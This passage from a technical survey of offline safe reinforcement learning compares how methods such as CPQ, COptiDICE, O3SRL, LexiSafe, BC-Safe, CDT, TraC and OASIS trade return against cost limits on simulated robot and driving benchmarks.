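An adjustable multiplier reaches the same extremes more slowly. If every estimate is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the penalty disappears. If every estimate is above it, no policy can bring $\hat C$ down to $\kappa$, so $\lambda$ keeps rising. With a step size of 0.0001, a constant excess of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 10 over 100,000 updates. One unit of predicted cost then offsets at least ten units of return, and the policy settles on the actions with the lowest predicted cost, even if they earn little return.

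Small errors in estimated cost matter most near the limit. When the limit restricts return, the best policy uses its whole budget, so its true cost is exactly at the limit. A learner that finds good policies will therefore end up near the limit, where a small bias can change whether a policy is judged to satisfy it.

Random errors don't cancel out either, because a policy that maximises $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$ tends to choose actions whose reward the critics overestimate or whose cost they underestimate. These errors are largest for unfamiliar actions. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the erratic results of critic-based methods on their benchmark. They argue that minor bias rarely matters much in offline learning without constraints, but that with a cost threshold, underestimating the cost can make the penalty negligible and overestimating it can make the policy far too cautious.

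### Treating unfamiliar actions as costly

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), developed by Xu and colleagues, assigns a high cost to any action unlike those in the data to help prevent underestimates. It first trains a variational autoencoder on the recorded states and actions. This network compresses each action into a short code and reconstructs the action from it. Codes for familiar actions stay close to a standard bell curve, so CPQ flags an action as unfamiliar if its code is further from that curve than a threshold $d$.

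The cost critic then has two objectives. It should fit the recorded costs, and it should give high estimates to flagged actions:

$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal D}\Bigl[\bigl(Q_c - \mathcal T^{\pi} Q_c\bigr)^2\Bigr] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal D,\, a \sim \nu}\bigl[Q_c(s,a)\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the dataset, $\mathcal T^{\pi} Q_c$ is the training target given at the start of this section, and $\nu$ produces the flagged actions. The weight $\alpha$ rises until the average estimated cost of these actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

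Xu and colleagues first tried to use this critic with an ordinary multiplier, but it worked poorly because the inflated estimates spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data. They replaced the penalty with a filter:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\Bigl[\mathbb 1\bigl(Q_c(s',a') \le \kappa\bigr)\, Q_r(s',a')\Bigr].$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if an action's estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Future reward therefore counts as zero when it follows an action whose estimated cost is over the limit. The policy maximises $Q_r$ multiplied by the same indicator.

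The filter depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that reward is non-negative, which makes zero the lowest value an action can have. If a robot loses reward by moving away from its goal, a permitted action could have a negative value and rank below a forbidden action with a value of zero.

Inflated costs also travel backwards in time, because each estimate includes the estimates for later actions. Take a task with no real cost at all, and suppose that in every state the policy chooses a flagged action with probability $q$. If flagged actions have an estimated cost of $1.5\kappa$, the estimate for a familiar action settles at

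$$Q_c = \frac{\gamma\, q \times 1.5\kappa}{1 - \gamma(1-q)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $q = 0.05$, this is $1.25\kappa$. A policy that picks unfamiliar actions one time in 20 therefore makes every familiar action look too costly, even though nothing in the task is harmful. The threshold for $q$ is a little above 2 per cent. Once every action in a state fails the filter, they all have a filtered value of zero, so the policy objective ranks them equally, whether familiar or unfamiliar.

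The calculation is simplified, since a real policy chooses flagged actions more often in some states than in others. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in their experiments, where CPQ's cost was sometimes below the limit because the detector had flagged actions that were in the data.

Those experiments used three simulated walking robots, with the torque on their joints as the cost. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy with low return and half from an unsafe one with high return. CPQ stayed within the cost limit and had higher return than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. Torque is probably an easy cost to learn because a robot uses some at every step, so every row of data is informative. Collisions are rare, so most rows contain little information about them.

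CPQ also comes with a theorem that the critic's estimate of the policy's cost ends up within the limit. If that estimate is too low, the true cost can still exceed the limit.

### What happened on the benchmark

The table gives average results from Liu and colleagues as normalised return/normalised cost. COptiDICE, in the last row, does not use a cost critic in the same way.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within the limit (of 38) |
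|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 14 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |

CPQ produces both risky and timid policies. On CarButton1, where a simulated car has to reach and press buttons while avoiding hazards, it had the highest return of the seven methods compared, 0.42, but its normalised cost was 9.66. That is seven times the 1.38 of a policy that imitated the whole dataset, so CPQ's detector can't have kept it close to the behaviour in the data. On CarButton2, CPQ's normalised cost was 12.51.

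On the driving tasks, the same algorithm had almost no cost, but its return was below zero, which is worse than the worst recorded drive. It still passed the safety test on all nine tasks. A parked car would also pass because it can't speed or leave the road, but it would earn nothing for progress.

The car probably did not just stand still, though. MetaDrive's cost limits are 10, 20 and 40, and if the car had the same mean cost $C$ under each, its average normalised cost would be about $0.058\,C$. A figure of 0.06 then corresponds to roughly one unit of cost per drive. That would fit a car that runs off the road soon after the start, if leaving the road ends the episode. The averages can't confirm this, but if it happened, the safety score was near-perfect because the drives ended before the car could accumulate much cost.

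The pattern extends beyond MetaDrive. CPQ stayed within the limit on 20 tasks, but its return was 0.05 or less on 14 of them. The other six include some successes, such as the car-circling task in Bullet-Safety-Gym, where its return was 0.71 at a normalised cost of 0.33. BEAR-Lag shows the same pattern on MetaDrive, where it stayed within the limit on every task but had an average return of 0.02.

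These results fit the account of critic error given above but don't prove it, because the tables report return and cost, not the critics' predictions. Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues also fit that account. When they trained the methods on more of the data, cost fell for most of them, and the cost of BCQ-Lag and CPQ was especially sensitive to the amount of data. When they relabelled a small share of high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, CPQ's return on Safety-Gymnasium dropped sharply and its cost rose.

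### Working with the distribution of visits

COptiDICE avoids scoring actions one at a time. It searches directly over the occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$, as in the linear program of the previous section, but with a penalty for departing from the data. In outline, it solves

$$\max_{\mu}\ \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a) - \alpha\, D(\mu \,\|\, \mu_D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le \bar\kappa,$$

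together with the equations that make $\mu$ achievable by some policy. $D$ measures the distance from the data distribution $\mu_D$, and $\bar\kappa$ is the limit expressed per step. Since the learner has only the recorded rows, it estimates a weight $w(s,a) = \mu(s,a)/\mu_D(s,a)$ for each of them. The policy then imitates the rows in proportion to their weights.

This removes the need to guess the cost of unrecorded actions, but the estimated cost is now a weighted average of recorded costs, so it is only as accurate as the weights. Suppose 5 per cent of rows have a cost of 1, and the trained policy visits them 0.4 times as often as the data did. Its true cost over 1,000 steps is 20. If the estimated weight is 0.2, the predicted cost is 10, and the policy appears to meet a limit of 10 although its true cost is twice that. The final imitation step can add further error, as the previous section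 described.

On DSRL, COptiDICE exceeded the cost limit on 30 of the 38 tasks, including all nine driving tasks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, attribute COptiDICE's poor results to inaccurate weights. On HalfCheetahVelocity, by contrast, it had a cost of zero but a return of only 0.65, while two other methods stayed within the limit with returns of 0.88 and 1.00.

### Choosing the multiplier by trial

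*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduces O3SRL, which keeps the penalty but changes how the learner sets it. Updating the penalty's multiplier normally requires off-policy evaluation, or estimating a new policy's cost from data that other policies produced. The paper counts four such evaluations per round in the algorithm of Le and colleagues, and errors in these estimates can build up over many rounds.

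O3SRL chooses from a short list of multipliers instead, usually five values from 0 to 5. Each round has three steps:

1. The algorithm draws a multiplier $\lambda$ and replaces every recorded reward with $r - \lambda\,(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa)$.
2. An ordinary offline learner, which knows nothing about constraints, makes ten updates to the policy using these altered rewards.
3. A bandit algorithm called EXP3 adjusts the probability of drawing each multiplier in later rounds.

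EXP3 is a bandit algorithm, which means it chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it learns only by trying them. Here it looks for the multiplier that gives the current policy the lowest altered return. When the policy's cost is high, large multipliers lower the altered return, so EXP3 becomes more likely to choose them. When the cost is low, a small multiplier gives the lower altered return, and the penalty weakens.

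The main experiment used a limit of 5 on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, stricter than any of the benchmark's original limits.

| Task | BEAR-Lag | CPQ | COptiDICE | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.53 / 18.60 | 0.09 / 2.20 | 0.53 / 10.83 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| CarRun | 0.25 / 30.17 | 0.93 / 0.20 | 0.91 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| DroneRun | −0.21 / 14.85 | 0.29 / 2.35 | 0.68 / 15.02 | 0.32 / 0.68 |
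| AntRun | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 3.26 | 0.33 / 0.14 |
| BallCircle | 0.85 / 10.92 | 0.56 / 1.11 | 0.71 / 9.41 | 0.62 / 0.06 |
| CarCircle | 0.73 / 7.39 | 0.71 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 10.82 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | 0.84 / 15.40 | −0.21 / 0.70 | 0.26 / 3.68 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| AntCircle | 0.67 / 19.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.18 / 17.40 | 0.48 / 0.00 |

Of the nine methods compared, only O3SRL kept its mean cost within the limit on every task, and its return still averaged 0.51. CPQ stayed within the limit on five tasks, but its return was 0.03 or less on three of those.

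On DroneRun, the mean cost was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three training runs. Because costs can't be negative, two runs must have had a cost of about zero and the third a cost of about twice the limit. One of the three trained drones was therefore unsafe by the benchmark's standard. With six training runs, the mean was similar, at 0.74.

An experiment on DroneCircle shows the bandit's contribution by training five separate policies, each with a different multiplier fixed throughout training. The entries again give return and normalised cost.

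| Cost limit | Lowest (0) | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest (5) | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 / 18.18 | 0.86 / 16.52 | 0.55 / 2.47 | 0.47 / 0.00 | 0.39 / 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.90 / 2.27 | 0.87 / 2.21 | 0.82 / 1.88 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.42 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

At a limit of 40, no fixed multiplier comes close to the limit without exceeding it. The third multiplier exceeds it, and the fourth leaves 92 per cent of it unused. O3SRL switches among multipliers to reach a policy between these two, and its return is 0.13 higher than that of the best fixed multiplier that stays within the limit. At a limit of 5, the return is only 0.02 higher, and the main benefit is that nobody has to test policies in the simulator to find the right multiplier.

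Some of that testing is still needed, because someone has to choose the largest multiplier on the list. When the maximum was 2 instead of 5, normalised cost on DroneCircle rose from 0.23 to 13.32, and cost on two other circling tasks was seven or eight times the limit. With a maximum of 10, cost on DroneCircle was zero but return fell from 0.49 to 0.37. Increasing the number of policy updates between draws from ten to 100 raised mean cost on DroneCircle to nearly five times the limit.

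The spacing of the multipliers in the list can matter more than the cost limit. With evenly spaced multipliers, O3SRL had a return of about 0.46 and zero cost on DroneCircle whether the limit was 5, 20 or 40. The tables above use a list that has more small values and is spaced according to the limit.

O3SRL's convergence theorem also assumes more than the experiments provide. It requires an offline learner that finds nearly optimal policies for the altered rewards and a value estimate that is correct on average. So although the method removes the separate evaluation step, it still relies on value estimates from fixed data. The experiments also use only the last policy, trained with ten updates per round, while the theorem covers a mixture of policies.

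On seven more Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10, O3SRL stayed within the limit on six and exceeded it on the other, with a normalized cost of 1.31. On one of the six, which involves a swimming robot, its return was 0.05 at zero cost, so timid policies still occur, though less often than before.

### Training for safety before reward

LexiSafe, by Yang and colleagues, separates the two objectives by first training the policy to lower its cost and then adjusting the same network to raise its return. It is named after lexicographic order, which sorts words by their first letter before their second.

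LexiSafe trains its critics with implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for actions that appear in the data. It therefore avoids the unfamiliar next actions that cause problems in CPQ, and needs no detector for them. The cost critic gives more weight to the costlier recorded actions in each state to avoid underestimating cost. In the safety phase, the policy imitates each recorded action with weight $\exp(-\beta_c A_c)$, where $A_c$ is the action's estimated cost relative to what is typical for that state and $\beta_c$ sets how strongly $A_c$ affects the weight. In the reward phase, the weight becomes $\exp(\beta_r A_r - \lambda A_c)$, where $A_r$ is the same comparison for reward.

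The second formula includes the multiplier again because training for reward could otherwise undo what the network learned about safety. The multiplier is updated as in BCQ-Lag above. Yang and colleagues suggest computing the estimated cost $\hat C$ from a random batch of the dataset. If that means averaging recorded costs, $\hat C$ measures the behaviour policy's cost, and $\lambda$ would rise on data from an unsafe policy even if the new policy were already safe. Their version for several costs averages the cost critic's estimates instead, so the update depends on the critic again.

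LexiSafe's ranking is also less strict than the fully lexicographic rule its name suggests, which would accept only policies with the lowest achievable cost and use return to break ties. Its second objective allows any policy with expected cost up to $\kappa$, as in the usual constrained problem, so the method is new mainly in its order of training.

On the 12 tasks in the main comparison, LexiSafe's mean cost was always within the limit. Return averaged 0.79 on five running and swimming tasks, at a normalised cost of 0.65, and 0.61 on seven Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, at a normalised cost of 0.50. LexiSafe used more of its cost budget than O3SRL did, and none of its 12 returns was close to zero, the lowest being 0.22 on BallRun. But the comparison leaves out the button-pressing tasks, where CPQ's policies were riskiest, the driving tasks, where they were most timid, and DroneRun, the hardest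 of the Bullet tasks for O3SRL.

Yang and colleagues tested the version of LexiSafe for several costs on one driving task, with crashes and speeding as separate costs. LexiSafe lowered crashes first, then speeding, and then raised return while keeping both costs within their limits. It also worked with the two costs in the opposite order. For comparison, they trained an ordinary offline learner on reward minus a weighted sum of the costs, with the weight on crashes set from 10 to 5,000 times the weight on speeding. No setting gave a satisfactory policy. These results support training in phases over a fixed penalty, but only on one easy road layout with dense traffic.

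The safety theorem for LexiSafe assumes full coverage and bounds the policy's cost after the safety phase, before training for reward begins. It allows the cost to exceed the limit by an amount that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of rows. At the discount factor of 0.995 used in the LexiSafe experiments, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 40,000. With a million rows and a network of 10,000 parameters, the allowed excess is more than 4,000 if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, even though the total discounted cost can never exceed 200 when each step costs at most 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be loose for deep networks and that the coverage assumption is hard to check in practice.

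## How much return is lost by imitating only safe data?

Behaviour cloning needs no cost critic. It treats the dataset as a set of worked answers, each pairing a recorded state with the action taken there, and trains the policy to predict that action:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal D}\bigl[\log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

The behavior cloning formula includes neither reward nor cost, so they affect the learned policy only through the choice of training data. BC-All trains on every trajectory in the dataset, while BC-Safe trains only on those within the cost limit.

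### What a clone inherits

In the ideal case, with plenty of data and an accurate network, a clone visits states and takes actions in the same proportions as the drives it copied, so its mean return and mean cost match theirs. Suppose a dataset holds 100 drives of three kinds, and the cost limit is 10.

| Kind of drive | Number | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Brisk | 20 | 8 | 9 |
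| Reckless | 40 | 12 | 30 |

BC-All has a return of 8, but its cost of 13.8 is over the limit. BC-Safe stays within the limit, with a return of 5.33 at a cost of 3. A policy that copied only the brisk drives would also stay within the limit, with a return of 8 at a cost of 9. BC-Safe has a lower return than that policy because the safe data contain twice as many cautious drives as brisk ones, and the filter does not separate them.

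The filter is also stricter than the benchmark's constraint, which limits only mean cost. In the earlier two-action task with a limit of 1, BC-Safe would keep only the careful episodes and earn 6, while mixing the two actions earns 8.

Training only on safe data doesn't guarantee a safe policy. If a recorded robot had a low cost only because of a lucky start, BC-Safe still learns to imitate its driving, including in layouts where a hazard may be in the way.

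*Certified Safety Curation* uses a simple corridor to show what can go wrong when one instead keeps all the data and gives safe actions more weight. At each step a walker takes a safe action or a risky one, and the state contains only the step number. A fifth of the recorded walkers always choose safely, while the others do so 70 per cent of the time. Over ten steps, 22 per cent of the recorded walks contain no risky action. A policy cloned from all the data chooses safely 76 per cent of the time at every step, so only 6 per cent of its walks contain no risky action, although its mean cost is the same as in the data.

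Weighting each safe action 20 times as heavily as a risky one raises the clone's rate of safe choices to 98.4 per cent, but almost every 1,000-step walk still includes a violation. Cloning only the zero-cost walks gives a policy that never takes a risky action. The corridor is an extreme case, because real states reflect some of the consequences of earlier actions. LexiSafe, from the previous section, also weights individual actions, yet it kept its mean cost within the limit on 12 tasks.

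### The loss varies from task to task

In the 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues, BC-All averaged a normalised return of 0.34 and a normalised cost of 2.30 over 15 representative Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while BC-Safe averaged 0.27 and 0.60. Over all 21 tasks in the suite, BC-Safe lowered the average return from 0.46 to 0.34 and the average cost from 3.03 to 0.75. Imitating only safe data therefore cut the average cost by about three quarters and the average return by a fifth to a quarter.

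Results for single tasks look quite different. *Certified Safety Curation* compares methods on 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 20 for the running and swimming tasks and 25 for navigation. The table gives raw return/raw cost. Its last column shows the highest return achieved within the budget by any of three methods trained on the full dataset. These are CPQ and COptiDICE, from the previous section, and CDT, a sequence model explained below.

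| Task | BC-All | BC-Safe | Change in return | Best of CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2876 / 175 | 2871 / 6 | −0.2% | CDT, 2946 / 12 |
| HalfCheetah | 2596 / 106 | 2170 / 3 | −16% | CDT, 2756 / 5 |
| Hopper | 993 / 131 | 365 / 18 | −63% | CDT, 1457 / 14 |
| CarGoal1 | 15.59 / 22.4 | 10.12 / 9.0 | −35% | COptiDICE, 15.86 / 16.0 |
| PointGoal1 | 17.46 / 36.9 | 10.44 / 12.6 | −40% | CPQ, 18.68 / 11.6 |
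| PointGoal2 | 14.97 / 76.6 | 7.09 / 21.4 | −53% | none |
| PointButton1 | 7.45 / 50.9 | 1.59 / 19.9 | −79% | none |
| CarButton1 | −3.11 / 43.4 | 2.10 / 22.3 | higher | none |

On Ant, where a simulated four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, BC-Safe removed nearly all the excess cost and lost almost no return. The safe trajectories in that dataset probably earn about as much return as the unsafe ones. On CarButton1, filtering out the unsafe trajectories halved cost and raised return, so the discarded trajectories must have been poor examples for both safety and return.

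On CarGoal1, BC-Safe's return was about 35 per cent lower than BC-All's, even though BC-All was already within the budget of 25. The BC-All figure comes from a single training run tested on 100 episodes, and a second run could exceed the budget. However, Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on this task. Their BC-All policies had a normalised cost of 0.33. If mean cost was the same at all three limits, it was about 11, well below the tightest limit of 20. Normalised return was 0.39 with BC-All and 0.24 with BC-Safe.

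The last column helps separate the return lost to the safety constraint from the return lost to this particular filter. On Hopper, BC-Safe earned 365, while CDT earned 1,457 with the same data and budget, more than BC-All earned without any limit. A safe policy could therefore have earned at least 1,092 more than BC-Safe did. On HalfCheetah, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, too, some method complied and still earned more than BC-All. There is no such evidence for PointGoal2 and PointButton1, so the lower return there could be due to the constraint itself or to missing data.

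The leading method in the column varies by task, and picking the right one requires testing in the simulator. The figures for CPQ and COptiDICE also come from three training runs with widely varying results. For example, COptiDICE's mean cost on CarGoal1 has an interval of plus or minus 8.1.

BC-Safe also had a much lower return than BC-All on two of five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a cost budget of 10. On BallRun, where only 9 per cent of trajectories are within that budget, BC-Safe's return was 276, compared with 825 for BC-All. On DroneRun, BC-All had a return of 383 at a cost of 36.5, BC-Safe had a return of 160 at zero cost, and CDT had a return of 402 at a cost of 2.9. The loss on DroneRun may depend on the budget and the training setup, because BC-Safe had a slightly higher return than BC-All on the same task in the DSRL results, which are averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40.

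BC-Safe exceeded the budget on three of these 20 tasks, although its training data contained no unsafe trajectory. Its mean cost was 37 on Swimmer, where the budget was 20, and 33 on PointButton2 and 44 on PointCircle2, where the budget was 25. *Certified Safety Curation* attributes the larger excesses to cloning error. It also notes that the filter accepts every trajectory with a cost up to the budget, so the clone has little margin.

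A filter that leaves more margin loses more return. The same work trains a scoring network to rank trajectories by how safe they look, then clones the best-ranked ones. A statistical test on 200 labelled trajectories can certify the share of unsafe ones in the selection. When the test was omitted and the same labels were used to estimate the size of the selection, this filter had a lower mean cost than BC-Safe on nine of the 11 tasks where both complied. But its return was lower on Ant (2465, against 2871 for BC-Safe) and PointGoal1 (8.27, against 10.44).

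Two further experiments tested whether BC-Safe is safe only because it imitates low-return behaviour, and whether it needs to filter whole trajectories. The first cloned an equal number of the lowest-return trajectories. This kept cost within the budget on only eight of 15 tasks and went far over it on four of the five running and swimming tasks, so low return alone does not explain BC-Safe's safety. The second cloned safe segments instead of whole safe trajectories, which keeps far more data. Return on PointGoal1 rose to 21.31, but cost was 38.75, and the method stayed within the budget on only two of 15 tasks. A robot speeding towards a hazard incurs no cost until it arrives, so a filter on short segments keeps the approach and removes only the collision.

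### Conditioning on a return and a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which several of the DSRL researchers published in 2023, trains on both safe and unsafe trajectories. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it predicts the next action from a sequence of recent states and actions. Each step in the sequence is also labeled with the return and the cost still to come, which are known during training because the trajectory is complete.

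At test time, a user supplies a target return and a target cost, such as 400 and 10. If the first step earns a reward of 2 and incurs a cost of 1, the targets become 398 and 9. The same network can therefore work with several cost limits.

Nobody knows the best return available at each cost limit, so a user can easily request an impossible combination. If the dataset contains returns of 400 only at costs of 30 or more, the network has no example of a return of 400 at a cost of 10 and might exceed the limit to reach that return. CDT therefore adds artificial examples to the training data. Each example takes the recorded trajectory with the highest return within the cost target and labels it with an impossible pair of targets. This trains the network to stay within the cost target and fall short of the return target when it can't meet both.

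On DSRL, with the usual three limits and three training runs, CDT stayed within the limit on 21 of the 38 tasks. Its return was at least as high as BC-Safe's on 19 of those 21, often by a wide margin. On the car-circling task of Bullet-Safety-Gym, for example, CDT's return was 0.75 and BC-Safe's was 0.50. So CDT recovers much of the return that filtering loses, but it stays within the limit on ten fewer tasks than BC-Safe. It exceeded the limit on all eight Goal and Button tasks, on the car-circling tasks of Safety-Gymnasium and on two driving tasks, where its normalised cost was 1.10 and 2.41.

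*Certified Safety Curation* tested lowering the cost target as a remedy by training CDT three times per task and running each network at several cost targets, with 100 episodes for each setting. Entries are raw return/raw cost.

| Task | Budget | Cost target 5 | Cost target 10 | Cost target equal to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 20 | 157 / 6.9 | 158 / 11.4 | 161 / 21.5 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 40.2 / 10.2 | 40.1 / 14.9 | 40.9 / 32.2 |
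| CarGoal1 | 25 | 24.76 / 40.9 | 25.40 / 38.8 | 26.09 / 37.8 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 20.93 / 100.4 | 21.75 / 101.0 | 21.49 / 101.2 |

On Swimmer and PointCircle2, lowering the cost target reduced cost by two thirds and return by about 2 per cent. On CarGoal1, the lowest target gave the highest cost, and on PointButton1 the target made no difference. The other Goal and Button tasks also stayed over the budget at every target. With the safest target for each task, CDT stayed within the budget on seven of the 15 tasks, up from five when the target equalled the budget. Finding the safest target, again, requires test episodes in the simulator.

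*Certified Safety Curation* attributes the failures to CDT trying to fit a return-cost frontier that these datasets don't contain. Luck probably contributes too. A trajectory may have had low cost and high return as much because its layout had a clear path as because of the driving, and setting a low cost target doesn't make the path clear in the next episode. Liu and colleagues likewise report that CDT struggles with complex tasks that involve a lot of randomness. The choice of training data also matters, since CDT stayed within the budget on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 after retraining on trajectories selected for safety.

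### Learning from good and bad trajectories

BC-Safe makes no use of the unsafe trajectories, even though they contain information about what to avoid. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, developed a method called TraC that learns from both kinds. It has three stages:

1. TraC clones the whole dataset to obtain a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
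2. It ranks the safe trajectories by return and labels the top part desirable. All unsafe trajectories are undesirable, as are the lowest-return safe ones on some tasks.
3. It trains a new policy $\pi$, starting from the reference, to make desirable trajectories more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

The third stage gives each trajectory $\tau$ a score,

$$\psi(\tau) = \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

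where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The score is positive if the new policy is more inclined than the reference to take the recorded actions. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1 that the trajectory is desirable, and training minimises $-\log \sigma(\psi)$ for desirable trajectories and $-\log(1-\sigma(\psi))$ for undesirable ones. At the start the two policies are equal, so every score is 0 and every probability is one half.

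With the sigmoid, a trajectory that already has a very low score has almost no further effect on training. If the objective simply subtracted the log-probability of bad trajectories, the learner could improve it forever by making one bad action ever less likely. TraC also gives desirable trajectories more weight the higher their return, so it uses reward information that BC-Safe ignores. TraC scores segments of a trajectory on Safety-Gymnasium (three quarters of its length) and MetaDrive (one quarter), but the labels still come from the whole episode.

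Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all 38 DSRL tasks with the standard protocol. The averages are normalised return/normalised cost.

| | BC-All | BC-Safe | CDT | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.61 / 0.55 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.55 |
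| Tasks within the limit (of 38) | 7 | 31 | 21 | 34 |

The driving results give the clearest evidence that BC-Safe loses return unnecessarily. TraC used the same recorded drives, stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, and had at least twice BC-Safe's return on each. Its average return was also higher than BC-All's. CDT averaged 0.42 on these tasks, but Gong and colleagues put its average at 0.29 when the two tasks where it exceeded the limit are excluded.

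Part of TraC's advantage may come from a better choice of trajectories to copy. On MetaDrive, the desirable set is the top quarter of the safe drives, and the comparison doesn't include plain cloning of that quarter. In three tasks, when Gong and colleagues trained TraC on desirable trajectories alone, return was high and cost fairly low, but training on both desirable and undesirable trajectories worked best. Undesirable trajectories alone usually led to very low return and sometimes to very high cost, since a policy trained only on what to avoid has no example to follow. When the reference policy was not pretrained, average return on Bullet-Safety-Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and normalised cost rose to 2.71.

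Selecting for high return can make the cloned policy less safe if the safety labels are unreliable. In *Certified Safety Curation*, the trajectories that the scoring network selected for Hopper still included many unsafe ones, and keeping only the half with the highest return raised the clone's mean cost to 82, over four times the budget. TraC avoids this on DSRL because it has the exact cost of every trajectory.

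TraC exceeded the limit on four tasks: two car-circling tasks (normalised costs of 1.85 and 2.33), HalfCheetahVelocity (2.50) and SwimmerVelocity (3.21). On HalfCheetahVelocity, it did worse than BC-Safe and CDT, which both complied, with returns of 0.88 and 1.00. On the two tasks where a car presses buttons, TraC complied but had a slightly negative return, below BC-Safe's. Gong and colleagues chose different settings for each suite, including the share of trajectories labelled desirable.

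### Generating the missing trajectories

OASIS, Yao and colleagues' method from the discussion of coverage, is meant to generate the safe, rewarding trajectories that a dataset lacks. Its diffusion model is trained on short pieces of recorded trajectories, each labelled with its return and cost. To create a new piece, the model starts from a recorded state, fills the following states with random noise, and removes the noise step by step.

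At each of these steps the network makes two estimates of the noise, one that takes the desired return and cost $y$ into account and one that ignores them. OASIS combines them as

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_{y} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}),$$

where $\epsilon_y$ is the estimate with the targets and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the one without. With $w = 1$ the result is just $\epsilon_y$, and a larger $w$ pushes the trajectory further towards the targets. The cost target follows from the cost limit, and the return target from the range of returns in the original data. Separate networks then infer the action between each pair of neighbouring states and fill in the rewards and costs.

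Yao and colleagues then train BCQ-Lag on the generated dataset. They report that OASIS achieved better compliance and higher return than the methods they compared it with, across several tasks and types of dataset. If so, much of the improvement must come from the reshaped data, because BCQ-Lag is an old method with a poor safety record.

OASIS, like CDT, can be given incompatible targets. Even if no trajectory can combine the requested high return and low cost, the diffusion model will still produce a sequence of states, and the action network will still output an action for each pair of neighbouring states, even if no action could connect them. If the cost network then rates the result as safe, BCQ-Lag learns from an example that the simulator could never reproduce. Such errors are most likely where the original data are sparsest, which is also where generated data would be most useful.

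## What do methods that aim at zero violations gain and lose?

The methods described so far add up cost over an episode and compare the total with a limit. Another family checks whether the policy can still avoid every future violation from its current state, and optimizes return only in states where it can. These methods need no cost limit for training, and their measured costs are usually very low. Their returns vary widely, and several experiments help explain why return is lost.

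### The worst violation still to come

Wang and Zhang test their method on a Dubins car, a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car moves 0.1 units per step, its tightest turning circle has a radius of 1, and it must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8. If it is heading straight for the middle of the obstacle, it has to start turning about 0.7 units before the edge, or seven steps ahead. If it gets any closer before turning, its state is infeasible.

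Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, expresses this with the function $h(s)$ from the first section, which is positive where the constraint fails. The reachability value of a state is

$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s .$$

Each policy's path from a state has a highest value of $h$, and the state's reachability value is the lowest of these maxima across policies. The state is feasible if this value is zero or less. Unlike a cost critic's estimate, the reachability value records only the worst violation, and its threshold is always zero.

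Aiming for zero violations can reduce return even when every estimate is correct, because a policy with no violations can earn at most $F(0)$, while one that earns $F(\kappa)$ would still meet the benchmark's safety requirement.

### How FISOR learns feasibility from data

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced FISOR in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. The method maximises return in feasible states and minimises future violations in infeasible ones. It learns safety, reward and the policy in three separate processes, so that errors in an unfinished policy don't affect the critics.

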